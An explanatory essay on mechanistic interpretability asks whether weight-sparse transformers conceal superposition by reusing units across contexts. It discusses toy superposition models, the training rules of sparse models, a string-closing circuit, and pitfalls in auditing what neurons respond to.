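# Do sparsely connected networks hide superposition by reusing units across contexts?

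## Superposition and reuse of a unit across contexts

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a double-quoted string". Superposition is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because it leaves few internal parts that can be labelled with a single meaning. One response is to train networks in which almost every connection is zero, which makes their neurons easier to label. No published measurement settles whether these networks are free of superposition or still have it somewhere the usual checks don't cover. Hidden superposition has a possible precedent in the softmax linear unit, an activation function from 2022 that made many neurons easier to interpret but may have hidden other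 features.

### The parts of a transformer

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and passes on the outputs. Each output is a neuron. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. A residual channel is one coordinate of this vector. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth equals the input embedding plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, as shown in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

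Layers of neurons process each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. A head's query-key part determines how much the head copies from each position. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position the head can attend to, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The value-output part determines what the head copies. It uses those weights to average the value vectors from the same positions and writes the result into the residual stream. An attention channel is one number inside a query, key or value vector. A "unit" is any single number that a researcher can inspect, whether a neuron, an attention channel or a residual channel.

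Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are exactly zero, and L0 is the number of nonzero weights. Activation sparsity means that most units are zero on any given input, however many connections they have. The sparsest transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) have both, with about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations nonzero. In these models, a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges said to carry out one task. Researchers test such a claim by setting a unit or weight to zero (zero ablation) or to its average value (mean ablation) and seeing what changes.

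### Three features in two dimensions

The standard account of superposition is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). It treats each feature as a direction in activation space, so a layer stores several features by adding their directions.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, each as an arrow of length one. Three arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so the most even arrangement places them 120 degrees apart, as with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. Any two of these arrows have a dot product of −½, so if only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½.

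The two false readings are interference. Here a ReLU sets both to zero, so the features are recovered exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case and also gives a lower limit for such overlap. For d arrows of length one in m dimensions, the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different arrows is at least d(d − m)/m. For three arrows in a plane the limit is 1.5, which the triangle meets because each of its six ordered pairs contributes ¼.

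The readings become inaccurate when more than one feature is on. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU keeps the correct pair but at half strength. If feature 2 is on at less than half the strength of feature 1, its reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When all three features are equally on, the arrows sum to the zero vector, and no reader of any kind can distinguish that state from one in which all three are off.

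Sharing a dimension therefore reduces error if features are rarely on together. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for two features and a single dimension, where each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. A layer that gives the dimension to one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of p. A layer that stores the two as opposite directions, +1 and −1, makes errors only when both are on, which happens with probability p². Both readings are then wrong, so the expected error is 2p². This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half, and fifty times smaller at p = 0.01. The advantage requires the ReLU, because the best linear reader of the same code recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

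Networks can learn superposition in training, at least when they are small. Elhage and colleagues trained models to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the models represented only the two most important. When the features were equally important and each was active 5 per cent of the time, the models represented all five, as directions that formed a regular pentagon. The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct, and Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis.

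### Polysemantic units without superposition

In a trained network, we observe units rather than feature directions. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a neuron is polysemantic only if intervening on it also changes behaviour tied to each of the concepts it responds to. Superposition leads to polysemantic units, because when there are more feature directions than units, some units must be shared by several features. But the presence of polysemantic units does not imply superposition.

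A rotation is the simplest example of neurons responding to more than one feature without superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes and are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and the rotation can be reversed without losing information. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. Some computations also rely on this kind of mixing. For example, a network can multiply x by y as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Varying one input at a time will show that these neurons respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

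A network may also represent a property non-linearly, so that no fixed direction stands for it. For example, an activation might mean one thing when weak and another when strong. A layer might also work as a lookup table in binary. Each item would have its own pattern of bits, each bit would be part of many items' patterns, and no single bit would represent a property. Two features may also share a neuron by accident. Both surveys cite work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with more than enough neurons for their features, where random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two features and later training can leave them there.

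In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note published by Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah (2023) distinguishes two things that people confuse when they say a representation is spread over many units: composition and superposition. In his example, there are four colours and four shapes. Giving each coloured shape its own unit takes 16 units. Composition combines independent features, with one unit for each colour and one for each shape. This takes 8 units, and each feature can still be read from its own unit. A dense code gives each coloured shape an arbitrary on-off pattern and takes only 4 units. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and a linear readout can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

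Superposition and reuse across contexts both draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. Features that combine freely need a pattern for every combination, so the layer can represent at most m of them. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ of them, but reading them out requires a non-linear decoder. In the intermediate case, where only a few features are ever on at once, most combinations never occur, and the unused patterns can represent something else.

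### Twelve meanings from seven units

Reusing a unit across contexts takes advantage of those unused patterns. The unit represents different features in different contexts, and later parts of the network use the context to determine which feature it represents. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a layer has three shared units, A, B and C, and four context units that mark the text at the current position as Python code, German prose, a recipe or a chess record. Every unit is 0 or 1, and one context unit is on at a time. Unit A might mean "this list is nested" in Python and "the verb is still to come" in German. If each shared unit has a different meaning in each context, the layer can represent 12 meanings with 7 units instead of 12. The saving grows quickly with size. A layer with 1,000 shared units and 100 context units could represent 100,000 meanings with 1,100 units.

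A later neuron can compute "unit u in context c" as ReLU(u + c − 1), where the −1 is its bias.

| Shared unit u | Context unit c | u + c − 1 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron ReLU(u + c − 1) responds only when the shared unit u and the context c are both active, provided that neither activation exceeds 1. If u can reach 2, the neuron falsely outputs ReLU(1) = 1 when the context is off. It would then need a larger weight on the context and a lower bias, as in ReLU(u + 2c − 2).

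Gates of this general kind occur in trained language models. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that is active on German text in Pythia 70M, a small model with ordinary dense weights. Late neurons in the model continue common German word fragments, but only if the German neuron is active. Fixing the German neuron at its average value for English text more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token German sequences, which the researchers had picked because they depended on that neuron. The researchers speculate that the gate reduces interference from superposition by stopping unrelated text from partly activating the late neurons. The finding supports half of the illustration, because it shows that a later part of a network depends on the context, but not that the gated neurons represent something else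 when the text is in another language.

The first problem with reusing units is ambiguity when contexts mix. Suppose a Python comment contains German, and one position has to carry both A-in-Python and B-in-German. Units A, B, Python and German are all on, so four gates open, the two intended ones plus A-in-German and B-in-Python. The swapped pair, A-in-German and B-in-Python, would produce the same pattern. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* (Hayworth, 2012) describes it with one set of neurons for colour and another for shape, which together cannot distinguish "red circle and blue square" from "blue circle and red square". The paper uses the term "superposition catastrophe" for the blending of patterns. Transformers are partly protected because each token position has its own vector,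 so two contexts collide only where a single position needs both.

Linear readability is also lost. A linear reader computes αu + βc + γ, and to match the table it would have to give 1 when both units are on and 0 otherwise. For any α, β and γ, its values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the table, these sums are 1 and 0, so no linear reader can match it. If the 12 meanings are equally common and occur one at a time, the best linear estimate of one meaning from all seven units accounts for 5/11 of its variance, about 45 per cent, while the ReLU gate accounts for all of it.

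With a threshold, a weighted sum can select a single meaning, since u + c exceeds 1.5 only when both are on. But it cannot select some sets of meanings, such as A-in-Python and B-in-German, without also selecting A-in-German or B-in-Python. Olah makes the same point about a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. This is easy with one unit per coloured shape but impossible with separate units for colour and shape.

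### Whether reuse deserves the name

The answer depends on what counts as a feature. If each of the seven units is a feature, there are seven features on seven perpendicular axes. Unit and context together form an unambiguous code, which in Olah's terms is composition. On this view, unit A is no more in superposition than the word "bank" is. Barez and colleagues use the same word to make the related point that a reader may need the surrounding sentence to recognise which concept is present, but each concept, once identified, stays the same across contexts.

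There is also evidence that researchers overcount units with several meanings because they overlook a single meaning that explains when a unit fires. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that fire for every sense of an ambiguous word. The word's identity could be read from these neurons at 85 per cent and its sense at 42 per cent, and the neurons had little causal effect on how the model handled senses. The paper concludes that such neurons encode the form of the word and are no evidence of superposition.

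The conclusion changes if the twelve meanings are counted as the features instead. The direction for A-in-Python is A's axis plus Python's axis, and any two meanings that share a unit have a dot product of 1. Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, define superposition as requiring that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The twelve meanings meet both requirements in seven dimensions, as long as only one occurs at a time. The failures are also familiar from superposition, since unit A cannot be read alone and, as in the triangle example, errors appear when meanings occur together.

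*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) describes a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at each step, trained to hold several words at once over the same units. The network developed units dedicated to single letters and words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. This fits the p² arithmetic, in which the pressure against sharing a unit comes from features that must be on together. Features that belong to separate contexts are under much less of this pressure, so they are the most likely to share a unit.

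The count of twelve is the relevant one for judging a sparse network if later layers treat the twelve differently. If every later component that reads unit A does the same thing with it in all contexts, then A has one meaning, though perhaps an unfamiliar one, as with the word-form neurons. If those components use A differently depending on context, a label for A drawn from Python code is wrong for German prose. A network then has hidden superposition, in a fairly definite sense, when its units pass the usual checks for a single meaning but later parts of the network use context to recover more meanings than there are units.

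### Where to look for it

If a unit has different meanings in different contexts, a researcher who examines it only on Python code will find it monosemantic, and a circuit for a Python task will confirm that label. Finding the other meanings requires testing the unit on other text and checking what it does there, since a response without any effect may be noise.

Attention can act as a gate without any neuron of the form ReLU(u + c − 1). A head multiplies what it copies by how strongly it attends, so an active value channel has an effect only when a query at another position selects the channel's position. The query-key computation can therefore change a unit's role from one input to the next while the weights connected to the unit stay fixed.

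The residual stream is the hardest of the three to inspect because it adds up contributions from every layer. Two components that communicate only through the stream are connected by a virtual weight, which is the product of the first component's output weights and the second's input weights. Some virtual weights, called interference weights, are useless or harmful to the model and exist only because many connections share few dimensions. In the transformers of Gao and colleagues, the limit on activations applies to what each layer reads from and writes to the stream, not directly to the stream itself. A concept can therefore be spread across many channels even when every read and write is sparse. Gao and colleagues report something close to this in their circuits for harder tasks, where concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than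 in dense models.

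## How weight-sparse transformers are trained and what the rule leaves free

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their transformers to predict the next token, the usual objective for language models. After every update, a separate rule set most of the weights to zero. Neither the objective nor the rule refers to what a unit means. Units become easier to label as a by-product of having few connections, so features can still share a unit wherever sharing needs few connections.

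### The model and its data

The design follows GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the models have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and attention heads of 16 channels, and they read up to 256 tokens at a time. The researchers kept the heads small because small heads seemed closer to monosemantic, though they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it. GPT-2's version first subtracts the channel average, which would move a channel at zero slightly away from zero. Gao and colleagues replaced it with RMSNorm, which only divides the vector by its root mean square, so a channel at zero stays there.

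The training data is about 35 billion tokens of Python code that two other OpenAI models generated, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. This limits what we can learn from the models about context-dependent reuse. Reusing units saves more when there are more contexts that never occur together, and Python has fewer of these than general text. It still has some, such as comments, strings and function definitions, but finding no reuse in a model trained only on Python would be fairly weak evidence about a sparse model of ordinary web text.

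### Keeping only the largest weights

In each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, first adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Then the rule keeps a fixed share of the entries in each weight matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. The share is the same for every matrix. If it were one half, a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 would become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.

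The optimiser still computes gradients for weights at zero, so a connection can come back if a single update makes its weight larger in size than the smallest weight the rule would otherwise keep. The rule compares weights only by size, so one that serves two features in different contexts ranks as high as an equally large one that serves a single feature. The shared weight may even have an advantage if both contexts push it away from zero in the same direction.

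The models start dense. The number of nonzero weights, L0, falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate is proportional to 1/√L0, and without this adjustment the gradual decline brings no benefit.

Because training starts with a dense network, features could already share units when the connections begin to disappear, and some of that sharing might survive. Gao and colleagues mention that schedules in which L0 falls within the first few steps reach a similar loss. Comparing the units of models trained with the fast and gradual schedules would show whether the dense phase affects this sharing.

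The sparsest models keep 1 weight in 1,000. In a matrix with 2,048 input channels, that would leave a neuron with about two incoming weights on average, and some neurons with none. To reduce the number of dead neurons, the rule keeps at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel. The researchers are unsure whether they would do this again, because it raises the loss and may keep some irrelevant neurons alive. A random sample of units from these models could therefore look less monosemantic than the units the model depends on.

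A further rule limits activations. At each token position, a function called AbsTopK keeps the largest quarter of the values by absolute size and sets the others to zero. It applies to neurons, queries, keys, values, and what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. In a model with 2,048 residual stream channels, a layer can read at most 512 at one position. The researchers found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

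### What the rules limit

| Part of the model | Limited? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices | Yes | The same share of entries is nonzero in each, down to about 1 in 1,000 |
| Biases | Yes | Most are zero |
| Token embeddings | Yes | Most entries are zero |
| Neurons and attention channels | Yes | About 1 in 4 is nonzero at each position |
| Reads from and writes to the residual stream | Yes | About 1 in 4 is nonzero at each position |
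| Values in the residual stream itself | No | They are the sum of all earlier writes and are rarely exactly zero |
| Attention pattern over positions | No | A head can attend to one earlier position or to all of them |
| Bigram table | No | Every entry can be nonzero |

The bigram table holds a score for every pair of tokens, and the model adds the scores for the most recent token directly to its output. The sparse weights therefore don't have to store which tokens often follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the sparsest models. The table is unlikely to contain hidden superposition, because each entry concerns only one pair of tokens.

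The residual stream is a more likely place. Each write changes at most 512 channels, but four writes to different channels can fill all 2,048.

AbsTopK depends on context, because a channel survives only if it is large compared with the other channels at the same position. If only the largest of four channels is kept, a channel at 0.5 passes when the others are at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, but is set to zero when one of the others is at 3. In the real models, hundreds of larger channels would have to be active to exclude one that would otherwise pass. Still, a set of context signals could in principle switch off a weaker unit without any weights connecting them to it, though none of the circuits that Gao and colleagues describe relies on this.

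The rules also do not limit how many values a unit can take. To test whether the strength of a node's activation mattered, Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. For a given total number of weights, the two-valued circuits generally did better when more of the weights were nonzero, which is the reverse of the pattern for circuit size. One node in a circuit for nested lists took one level for text outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list.

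One possible explanation is that when connections are scarce, units carry more information in how strongly they activate. A unit that encodes three levels of nesting still represents one feature in different degrees, which is much less misleading than a unit with two unrelated meanings. But the result suggests that making circuits smaller doesn't always make their units simpler.

### What sharing costs in weights

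To illustrate with counts that are not from the paper, suppose ten later units read a feature. If the feature has its own residual channel, the model needs one weight to write it and ten to read it, 11 in total. If the feature is smeared over five channels, the writer and each reader need five weights, 55 in total. In general, a feature with r readers needs 1 + r weights on its own channel and k(1 + r) weights when smeared over k channels. A dense model has all of these weights anyway, but in a sparse model they displace other connections, which is why Gao and colleagues expect less smearing.

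Context-dependent reuse needs far fewer weights. The gate ReLU(u + c − 1) needs one weight from the shared unit u, one from the context unit c, and a bias. The transformers here use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so a slight signal passes when the gate should be closed, but the gate needs the same number of weights. Every neuron keeps at least four weights, which is enough for a gate.

Reusing units takes few extra weights, but that alone doesn't give the model a reason to do it. A neuron needs only one weight to read a dedicated channel, so reuse takes slightly more weights when there are channels to spare. Reuse becomes worthwhile when channels run short, and it can also save weights when two features have to pass through much of the network.

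Suppose two features never occur together, and each reaches its own final neuron through a chain of s connections. Separate chains need 2s weights. If the features share the chain up to its last connection, the shared part uses s − 1 weights, and each final neuron needs a weight from the shared unit, a weight from the context unit and a bias. The total is s + 5 parameters, which is less than 2s when s is greater than 5. For a chain of ten connections, sharing uses 15 parameters instead of 20. This count leaves out the parameters needed to compute the context, which other parts of the network may need anyway.

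Widening the model while holding L0 fixed would relieve a shortage of channels, but sharing a chain would still save nonzero weights. The weight limit therefore discourages smearing much more consistently than it discourages reuse.

In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao makes the stronger claim that the main advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that interactions are sparse and that there are no interference weights. According to the post, connections between features are sparse as long as each neuron or residual channel counts as one feature. Reusing a unit across contexts would break that condition. If unit A has one meaning in strings and another in comments, a single weight from A to a later unit connects both meanings to that unit, and one of those connections may be useless or harmful.

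### Smaller circuits and sparser activations

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability mainly by circuit size. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of Python code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, fixing all the other nodes at their average values. They measured circuit size as the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

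Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, closely copied the training method and mostly reproduced the difference in size, but also found that pruning can change what a unit does.

Small circuits are much stronger evidence against smearing than against reuse. A smeared feature needs many edges, but if a unit has a second meaning inside comments, that adds no edges to a circuit for closing strings. When announcing the paper, Gao and colleagues described their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit uses the same nodes for every prompt in a task, which is an advantage over methods that produce a new circuit for each prompt. But each task covers a narrow selection of Python code, within which the context hardly varies.

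The researchers also measured how concentrated the residual stream activations were. They used kurtosis because counting zeros is of little use when channels are rarely exactly zero. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when a few values are large and the rest are close to zero. If a fraction q of the values are +1 or −1 in equal numbers and the others are zero, the kurtosis is 1/q, so it is 10 when one value in ten is nonzero.

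The kurtosis of the final residual stream rose as L0 fell and as the total number of weights grew. Gao and colleagues chart the logarithm of the average kurtosis on a scale from about 2.25 to 4.25. If this is the natural logarithm, the highest kurtosis on the scale is about seven times the lowest.

Higher kurtosis means that large activations are rarer, but not that they have a single meaning. In the simple case above, a channel that is active on 5 per cent of tokens for one reason has a kurtosis of 20. A channel that is active on 1 per cent of tokens for a reason specific to strings, and on another 1 per cent for an unrelated reason in comments, has a kurtosis of 50, so the reused channel scores better.

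### Capability and cost

Sparser models are easier to interpret but less capable. Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights (L0) from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion. Lowering L0 with the total fixed made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Increasing the total with L0 fixed made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. The larger models have fewer nonzero weights per neuron and residual channel, and more units to spread features across.

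Training on more text reduced the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. This may be because a model that has learned more has to fit more into the same number of connections, or because better-trained models use more elaborate methods for the same tasks.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by handling them in large blocks, and the nonzero weights are scattered too irregularly for that. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Training has extra overhead because the weight gradients and the optimiser's running averages stay dense.

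Better software can recover part of the loss, and Drori reports training code that runs about three times faster. But Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close the gap, because routing each weight separately would need extra space for wiring. A year after the paper, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

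The evidence on hidden superposition therefore comes from small models with limited abilities. A more capable sparse model would presumably have to represent more features. Unless its width grew as fast as the number of features, it would have fewer units per feature and so be more likely to share them.

### A circuit that closes strings

The simplest circuit in the paper closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It comes from an older model with 118 million total weights, trained at several values of L0 at once, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes to the released code. The circuit uses an attention head in layer 10, so this model has more than the usual 8 layers.

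In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The embedding represents double and single quotes in separate residual channels, 205 and 207. In layer 0, neuron 2790 detects double quotes and neuron 863 detects single quotes. Both neurons write to residual channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it is a quote detector. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it is a quote type classifier.

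The head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type classifier as its value. Its query is a constant positive number, so its attention depends only on the keys. For example, if the opening quote scored 6 and 20 other tokens each scored 0, the head would give the opening quote about 95 per cent of its attention. The head copies the value from the opening quote to channel 83 at the end of the string. A positive value favours the closing token `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

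The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Layer 0 accounts for two reads, two neurons and two writes. The attention head accounts for two reads, a query, a key, a value and one write. Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, one leads into the key, one leads into the value, and one connects the value to channel 83. The query is constant, so it needs no incoming edge.

Even in this circuit, whether there is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If we ignore the exact strengths, channels 985 and 460 have the values (1, 1) for a double quote and (1, −1) for a single quote. These directions are perpendicular, so the two features occupy two dimensions without superposition, although each direction is at 45 degrees to the channels. Channel 83 represents both kinds of quote in one dimension, with opposite signs. This is superposition if "double-quoted" and "single-quoted"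 are two features, but not if they are two values of one feature. The choice makes little practical difference here, because a string cannot open with both kinds of quote, so the two never interfere.

Gao and colleagues tested the constant query on all their pretraining text, not only on the task. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) The constant therefore preserves most of the query channel's contribution, but the missing 18 per cent or so suggests that some of the query's variation with context is useful outside the task.

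Nine edges is also far fewer than usual. In the models used to compare sizes, the average circuit had several hundred to a few thousand edges. The researchers chose the string-closing circuit and two others to study by hand because these looked simple, and they spent about a day on each, partly to remove nodes that pruning had left.

The string-closing circuit's two neurons, key-query channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The corresponding totals are 283 for the circuit that handles nested lists and 100 for the one that handles variable types. Gao and colleagues see the low total of 41 as reason for optimism that someone could understand the string-closing circuit without data from the task.

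A second role for these components would show up in the other 32 edges. The pruned circuit gives no information about those edges, because pruning fixes the nodes outside the circuit at their average values. There is some evidence that context matters even inside the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports weights there whose function depends on earlier tokens.

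## Checking what a neuron responds to across all text

Researchers give each unit in a circuit a label that fits one task, such as "quote detector". The simplest way to test a label is to run the model on the full range of its training text and look at where the unit is active. This should reveal any second meaning the unit has in other contexts, provided the researcher looks at the right passages.

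### The check step by step

The researcher takes a labelled unit, runs the model on a large random sample of training text, and records the unit's activation at every token. Positive and negative activations go into separate lists because they can mean different things. The researcher then draws passages from each list, covering the strongest activations, the middle of the range, and values near zero. Someone then tries to write a single description that fits all of these passages, and tests it on new ones.

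The levels should be percentiles of the nonzero activations only. Otherwise, for a unit active on 2 per cent of tokens, most of the sample is text on which the unit is off. Gao and colleagues' display of randomly chosen residual stream reads has this problem. It shows passages at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but one node is exactly zero at the 5th percentile and another at the 95th, and some of the same passages appear for the two nodes.

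A description can fail because the unit is active where the description doesn't apply, which is how a second meaning would show up. It can also fail because the unit is off where the description does apply. This is weaker evidence against the description, because in a weight-sparse model AbsTopK may have set the unit to zero at a position where many other units were stronger. A researcher can also make almost any description fit by adding an "or". For example, "inside a double-quoted string or after a comment sign" may cover every passage, but it describes two features unless later layers treat the two cases alike.

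A unit's strongest activations can hide a second meaning. Suppose a unit has 90 per cent of its active tokens in strings, at strengths of 2 to 4, and 10 per cent in comments, at a strength of about 1. The ten strongest examples would all come from strings. Thirty active tokens chosen at random would miss the comments with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the active tokens were in comments, thirty would miss them 74 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 300. Sampling each kind of context separately requires far fewer tokens, since a few active tokens from comments would be enough to reveal the second meaning. Data from a task about strings contains no comments, so a sample of any size would miss it.

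### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly the strongest examples can mislead. The researchers fed 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels. The researchers represented each sentence by BERT's final vector at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They call the vector's 768 coordinates neurons, although these are closer to residual channels.

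The sentences in the Quora dataset that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Those in the Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those in the novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set looked like clear evidence of a concept, but the concept differed between datasets.

To see how common this was, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the strongest examples for a random neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were strong examples or random ones.

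| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But the strongest examples for random directions, which have no particular function in the network, looked as meaningful as those for neurons. The experiment therefore shows that a clear pattern in a unit's strongest examples from one collection is almost no evidence that the unit has a meaning. It is also poor evidence that BERT reuses its neurons across contexts.

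Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. The four collections occupy regions of BERT's activation space distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to tell them apart with high accuracy, and within each region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common subject, and they come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. A few unusual sentences also recur. The most outlying 1 per cent of the Quora questions accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left these out. The judges' imagination also contributed to the illusion, and some judges found patterns far more readily than others.

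BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection of text, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the fifths, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four collections.

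Even untrained networks can yield plausible labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a routine analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a sparse network, two obvious alternatives are an untrained network with the same number of nonzero weights and random directions in the trained network.

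Compared with random directions, the channels of a weight-sparse model should do better than BERT's did. Each layer of a dense model can read from any direction in the residual stream, so individual coordinates have little special status. But a neuron in a weight-sparse model reads only a few channels, while a random direction mixes all of them. If people found random directions as easy to label as the channels, the labels would mean very little.

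### Some nodes keep their meaning

Gao and colleagues checked whether the nodes in their string-closing circuit have the same interpretation across the entire pretraining distribution. Some were "exactly monosemantic" and some were not. The paper doesn't give a percentage or describe what the other nodes respond to outside the task. Those nodes could have a second meaning or just be noisy.

The paper's main successful example is the attention head's output to channel 83, which carries the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. The researchers show passages from the top and bottom 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent of its activations. The channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. This is close to the full check, since it uses all the training text and covers both positive and negative activations at several levels. But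 the researchers say in the caption that they picked this node by hand and that not all nodes are as monosemantic.

A random selection is more informative about the network as a whole. After removing dead nodes, Gao and colleagues sampled residual stream reads at random and found them "somewhat interpretable", especially given that such small models are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. They show a screenshot of a few nodes but used no blind judges and no random directions for comparison, so the result is weak by the standard of the BERT experiment. It is compatible with most nodes having one meaning, and also with many having two.

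Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internal units of language models, includes the weight-sparse model released by Gao and colleagues, so anyone can check more of its units. A larger audit could sample live nodes at random, weighting each by how much the loss rises when it is removed, so that units the model barely uses don't dominate the result.

### Meaning in the sign and the size

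The two signs of a channel also need separate descriptions. In channel 83 they stand for natural opposites, but the training rule doesn't require a channel's two signs to be related. If one feature made a channel v positive and an unrelated feature made it negative, one later neuron could compute ReLU(v) and another ReLU(−v). Each would need only one weight and no context unit, so this kind of superposition takes even fewer weights and units than reuse by context.

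In these models, the risk that negative values carry a second meaning is mainly in attention channels and residual channels. Neurons use the GELU activation function, which never outputs less than about −0.17, so their negative outputs have little range in which to encode a second meaning.

Looking only at a unit's highest activations can miss its main meaning as well as a second one. Gao and colleagues describe a channel in a sparse model, trained alongside a dense one, that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Someone who read only the highest activations would miss this pattern because the values are negative.

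The size of an activation can carry meaning in nodes besides the one that tracks how deeply a list is nested. Some of these, especially attention keys, activate more and more strongly as the text goes on, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. A label based on such a key's strongest activations might describe whatever tends to appear late in a file. Looking at passages that activate it moderately would show that it tracks position.

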